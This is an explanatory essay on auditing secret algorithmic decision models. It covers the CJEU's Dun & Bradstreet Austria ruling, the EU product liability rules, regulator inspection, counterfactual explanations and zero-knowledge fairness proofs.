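New York relied on employers to publish their audits, and very few did. But a company can let somebody check a model without publishing anything. Information remains a trade secret when its owner shares it with people who have a duty to keep it confidential, such as its own staff. Trade secrecy and accountability therefore conflict much less than companies imply when they refuse disclosure. They still conflict somewhat, because an explanation that helps a rejected applicant can also reveal part of the model.

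| Method | Who sees what | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A court or regulator weighs the secrecy claim | The judge or regulator sees the disputed material, and the decision subject gets an explanation | Whatever the judge or regulator lets the company withhold |
| Disclosure in a lawsuit over a defective product | The claimant and her experts see the relevant evidence, in confidence if necessary | The rest of the system |
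| Inspection or audit | Examiners see the design, data and results | The decision criteria, from rivals and the public |
| Counterfactual explanation | The decision subject sees a change that would have altered her result | Most of the formula |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A regulator, or anyone else, sees proof of how a hidden model did on a test | The formula, and sometimes the data |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

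An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts her efforts to find out why.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK her score and said that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The ruling became final and D&B told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough.

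CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert. The expert thought D&B should disclose at least the data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosures. The court had a particular reason to want a check, because the score D&B had sent CK suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

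In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and how, so that she can effectively contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise explanation that she could follow. A model's owner must explain it even if it is complex. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

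The CJEU's standard is lower than the expert's in some ways and higher in others. D&B may not have to give CK its formula, but the formula alone wouldn't be enough to satisfy the court. A statement of "equal weighting" also looks inadequate, because it doesn't show whether her age or address counted for or against her. D&B also has to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

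A company that claims a trade secret must now give the material to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a legal duty of secrecy. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, confirms that the authority or court does the balancing. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges accepted Northpointe's description of its own secret without examining it.

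The weakness of this arrangement is that CK may still have to trust somebody else's check. She wanted other people's scores so that she could test D&B's account, but under the ruling the scores go first to the authority or court, which may pass on all, some or none of them. The officials might be careless, as Vienna's seem to have been when they accepted D&B's two vague statements. Her case also took more than five years after she first won in court, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract.

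German courts are still working out how much detail the ruling requires in the SCHUFA cases. The right could also become narrower, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. CK's request would probably still have been allowed, because she wanted to contest a decision about herself. Uber's drivers might have had more trouble, since Uber had already argued that seeking data for collective bargaining was an abuse.

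### What it costs to withhold evidence

Unlike CK, who wanted an explanation, a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program will usually want compensation, and the manufacturer holds the evidence she needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, gives the manufacturer a financial reason to disclose it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, as Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Even a manufacturer that was not careless is liable for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, meaning one less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

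The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She can get help with this in stages:

- She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
- The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can limit who sees trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the material in a form that people can understand.
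- If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the manufacturer does disclose it but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult, because requiring that would defeat the purpose of the presumptions.

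A presumption of defect resembles how Cofone and Strandburg would treat an owner that can't justify a suspicious error profile, but it doesn't force anyone to reveal a secret. A company that values a secret at €5 million and faces one claim for €50,000 may prefer to say nothing and lose. If 200 people with similar injuries sue, silence will cost it €10 million, so it has good reason to disclose. In most cases the company should not have to make this choice, because the court can keep the evidence confidential.

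The directive also rules out some ways of avoiding liability. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Adding warnings to a defective product doesn't remove this liability, and the company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. In most countries, a company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter, so it can't strengthen this defence by skipping tests.

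None of this would have helped CK or OQ. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination alone or purely economic loss, such as a refused loan or phone contract. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over such harms where somebody was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gap this left. Lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

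The directive also has no direct effect for claimants until their own country's parliament writes it into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, while eight more countries, including Germany, had published bills. Austria, where CK lives, still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

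National laws will differ in what courts can make a company disclose about a secret model. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has. Finland's draft would only let courts order a company to provide existing evidence in a particular form, and they could not enforce the order with fines. A Finnish company that ignored the order would still face the presumption of defect. But a claimant may learn less in Finland, where a company could comply by handing over thousands of pages of logs, than in Denmark, where a court could order the company to summarise them.

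### Regulators, auditors and what they can test

A regulator can inspect a model while it is in use, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, Eli Talbert, a data scientist for the US military, distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people the system evaluates.

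Talbert thinks operational transparency is risky when people have strong incentives to improve their results, are technically able to work out how inputs affect decisions, and face a system that measures something other than the outcome it is meant to achieve. If all three are true, he would show the criteria to regulators but not to the public. His examples are credit scores and search rankings, which have both given rise to industries that sell better results.

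His second condition partly undermines his conclusion. If some people can already infer how a system works, secrecy mainly hurts those who can't. A credit-repair firm with thousands of clients can learn a lot about how a score works, while CK could learn almost nothing from her own score. Talbert's test also leaves out whether people become more deserving when they respond to the criteria. Credit scoring meets all three of his conditions, but Sallie Mae's borrowers paid late less often after the company prompted them to look at their scores.

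He accepts that keeping the criteria secret has drawbacks. People should at least know that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they should be able to challenge the decision. His division works best for details that regulators need but an individual could hardly use, such as the training records, and less well for explaining why a particular person was refused.

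American banks already give examiners or outside reviewers the validation reports and test results for their secret models, and sometimes the model weights and customer data, according to *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026). Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and ask for their source code. These arrangements suggest that a company can have its model checked while keeping it secret from the public.

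The strongest objection is that the regulator may do little with its access. Talbert considers the argument that people need public disclosure because agencies fail to enforce the law. He replies that publication only shifts enforcement to people who have no responsibility for the outcome, and that strengthening the agencies would be better. He wants independent auditors to have authority to inspect proprietary models, and he wants deployers to be required to tell regulators about statistically significant differences between groups.

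That is a reasonable plan for a legislature willing to pay for it, but a duty to inspect does not guarantee a competent inspection. New York's inspectors missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. Jahangir also questions whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act. Pasquale, discussing his own scheme of qualified transparency, warned that examiners may also come to identify with the firms they oversee or hope to work for them. Uddin and colleagues think the most common failure in American bank supervision may be a nominally independent reviewer who approves a model without properly examining it.

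One partial remedy is to let more than one group examine the model. Talbert points to the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved researchers work in secure rooms with restricted data that is never published. Researchers with similar access to lending models would have less reason than officials to avoid embarrassing a bank. A regulator could also publish the name of each system it examined, the tests it ran and the error profile it found. This would not reveal the formula, but it would let outsiders see if an examiner never found anything wrong.

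Examiners also have an advantage when testing a model that they lack when testing people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported answering American job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Applicants with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination across the market, but the experiment couldn't show which employers had discriminated because each received only a few CVs.

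An examiner can give a screening model the same CV under two different names. If the score changes, the name made the difference, and the examiner can repeat the test on thousands of other CVs the same afternoon. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg and others argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires owners to keep the right records and let examiners use them. If the owner refuses all access, an algorithm may be harder to test than a recruiter, because examiners can at least send test CVs to a recruiter.

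Swapping names also won't detect a model that ignores names but disadvantages the same applicants through their postcodes. To detect that, the examiner has to compare outcomes across real groups of applicants.

### What would have changed the result

In CK's case, the CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. For a loan it might read, "You would have been approved if you had earned €40,000 instead of €30,000." The applicant learns something she can use, and the lender reveals one fact about its formula.

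Such an explanation can be true and still mislead, as an invented example shows. A lender gives one point for every €1,000 of income and five for every year at the applicant's current address, subtracts ten for every open loan, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one open loan, so she has 30 points (30 + 10 − 10). She would have reached 40 by earning €10,000 more, by staying at her address for another two years, or by repaying the loan.

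All three explanations are accurate. If the lender gives her only the first, she may conclude that she can't do anything, although she might have been able to repay the loan that week. She could also follow the advice and fail. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €40,000, she gains ten points for income but loses ten for her address, so her score is still 30.

If the lender gives her all three explanations, she learns that one open loan counts for as much as €10,000 of income or two years at an address, so she knows the relative weight of every input in the model. A large model with hundreds of interacting inputs would take many more answers to reconstruct. Owners of simple formulas therefore face a conflict between full explanation and secrecy, but they probably have the least to protect.

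A counterfactual explanation is easy to check. A regulator can rerun the application with the change the explanation specifies and see whether the model approves it. The applicant can also check it by making the change and applying again, though the lender may have changed its model by then. The lender could protect her from this by promising to honour its explanations for, say, six months.

These explanations don't show whether the rule is fair. The applicant may learn that two more years at her address would have got her the loan and still object that how long she has lived there should not count.

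### Proving how a hidden model performed

To check whether a model treats groups differently, an examiner usually needs the model or a large set of its decisions, and anyone who receives them could leak them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk. It is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its secret lending model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. The bank and the regulator agree on a set of applications and a maximum difference of five percentage points between the two approval rates.

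First, the bank commits to its model by publishing a short code, *c* = Commit(*W*, *r*), calculated from the model's weights *W* and a random number *r*. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't later find a different model that produces the same code. *FairProof* (2024) explains that without a commitment, a model's owner could pass the test with a fair model and use another one on some of its customers.

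Second, the bank runs the test and produces a proof that it knows a *W* and an *r* that produce the code *c*, and that the model with weights *W* has a difference in approval rates of at most 0.05 on the agreed applications. Its software turns the whole calculation into equations, and the proof is built so that a false claim would have only a negligible chance of passing the check.

Third, the regulator runs a short program that takes the code and the proof and either accepts or rejects them. The regulator doesn't need the weights or have to repeat the bank's calculation.

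Uddin and colleagues tried a version of this on real American mortgage applications from 2022. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the result for each batch in under four seconds, or about two minutes in all. A second test, of how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, took about 15 seconds per proof, and checking all 32 proofs took 3.5 seconds. Approval rates for white and non-white applicants differed by 6.2 percentage points, exceeding the researchers' illustrative limit of five, so the model failed. A bank has little reason to volunteer such a proof, so a regulator would have to require it.

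The model was also tiny. It used four facts about each applicant, such as income and loan size, while a real lender may use dozens. The software could not process models that combine a large number of decision trees, which many lenders prefer. The researchers also hadn't built a separate commitment to the weights, though a proof made with one version of the model did fail when checked against another.

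*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handled a much larger model, with 47 million weights. On an ordinary laptop, it took 343 seconds to produce a proof and 16 seconds to check it, although the proof took up 1.2 gigabytes. It is fast because it calculates an upper limit on the difference between two groups from the model's weights and some summary statistics about the population, without running the model on individual cases.

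That limit is far too high to be informative, because a difference in approval rates can't exceed 100 percentage points. Among the smaller neural networks that the researchers trained to predict income, one had a real difference of 9.5 points between men and women and a proven limit of 5,700 points. Another had a real difference of only 0.7 points and a limit of 5,500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the limits to compare models of the same design, but a regulator who compared these two limits would hardly notice that the second model was about 13 times fairer.

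Tests of this size are still impractical for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a test on 32,768 applications would take 341 days. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) likewise concludes that such proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights, and proposes secure hardware instead. An isolated part of a computer chip runs the test at nearly normal speed and signs the result. The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into such chips before.

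Faster proofs would still show only that the bank did the agreed calculation correctly. Uddin and colleagues warn that if a regulator sets the limit too loosely, the proof gives false assurance with a cryptographic guarantee. A test can also miss a violation if the sample is too small. In their simulations, a model with a true difference of seven points failed a five-point limit 89% of the time when tested on 32,768 applications, but only 13% of the time when tested on 1,024.

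The bank could also choose data that favours it. In Uddin and colleagues' scheme, the regulator issues a random number that determines which applications are tested, so the bank can't pick them. But the bank could remove unfavourable applications from its files before the number arrives. Banks could be prevented from doing this by having to commit to the whole pool of applications when they file their regular reports, but the researchers haven't implemented this step. They also found that the software had treated a placeholder code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the result. Without the correction, the proof would have certified the wrong figure.

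Equal approval rates may also be the wrong thing to test. Two groups can have the same approval rate while the model refuses many more good borrowers in one of them. A bank could instead prove how often the model refuses good borrowers, but only if it had first lent to some of the people it would normally refuse.
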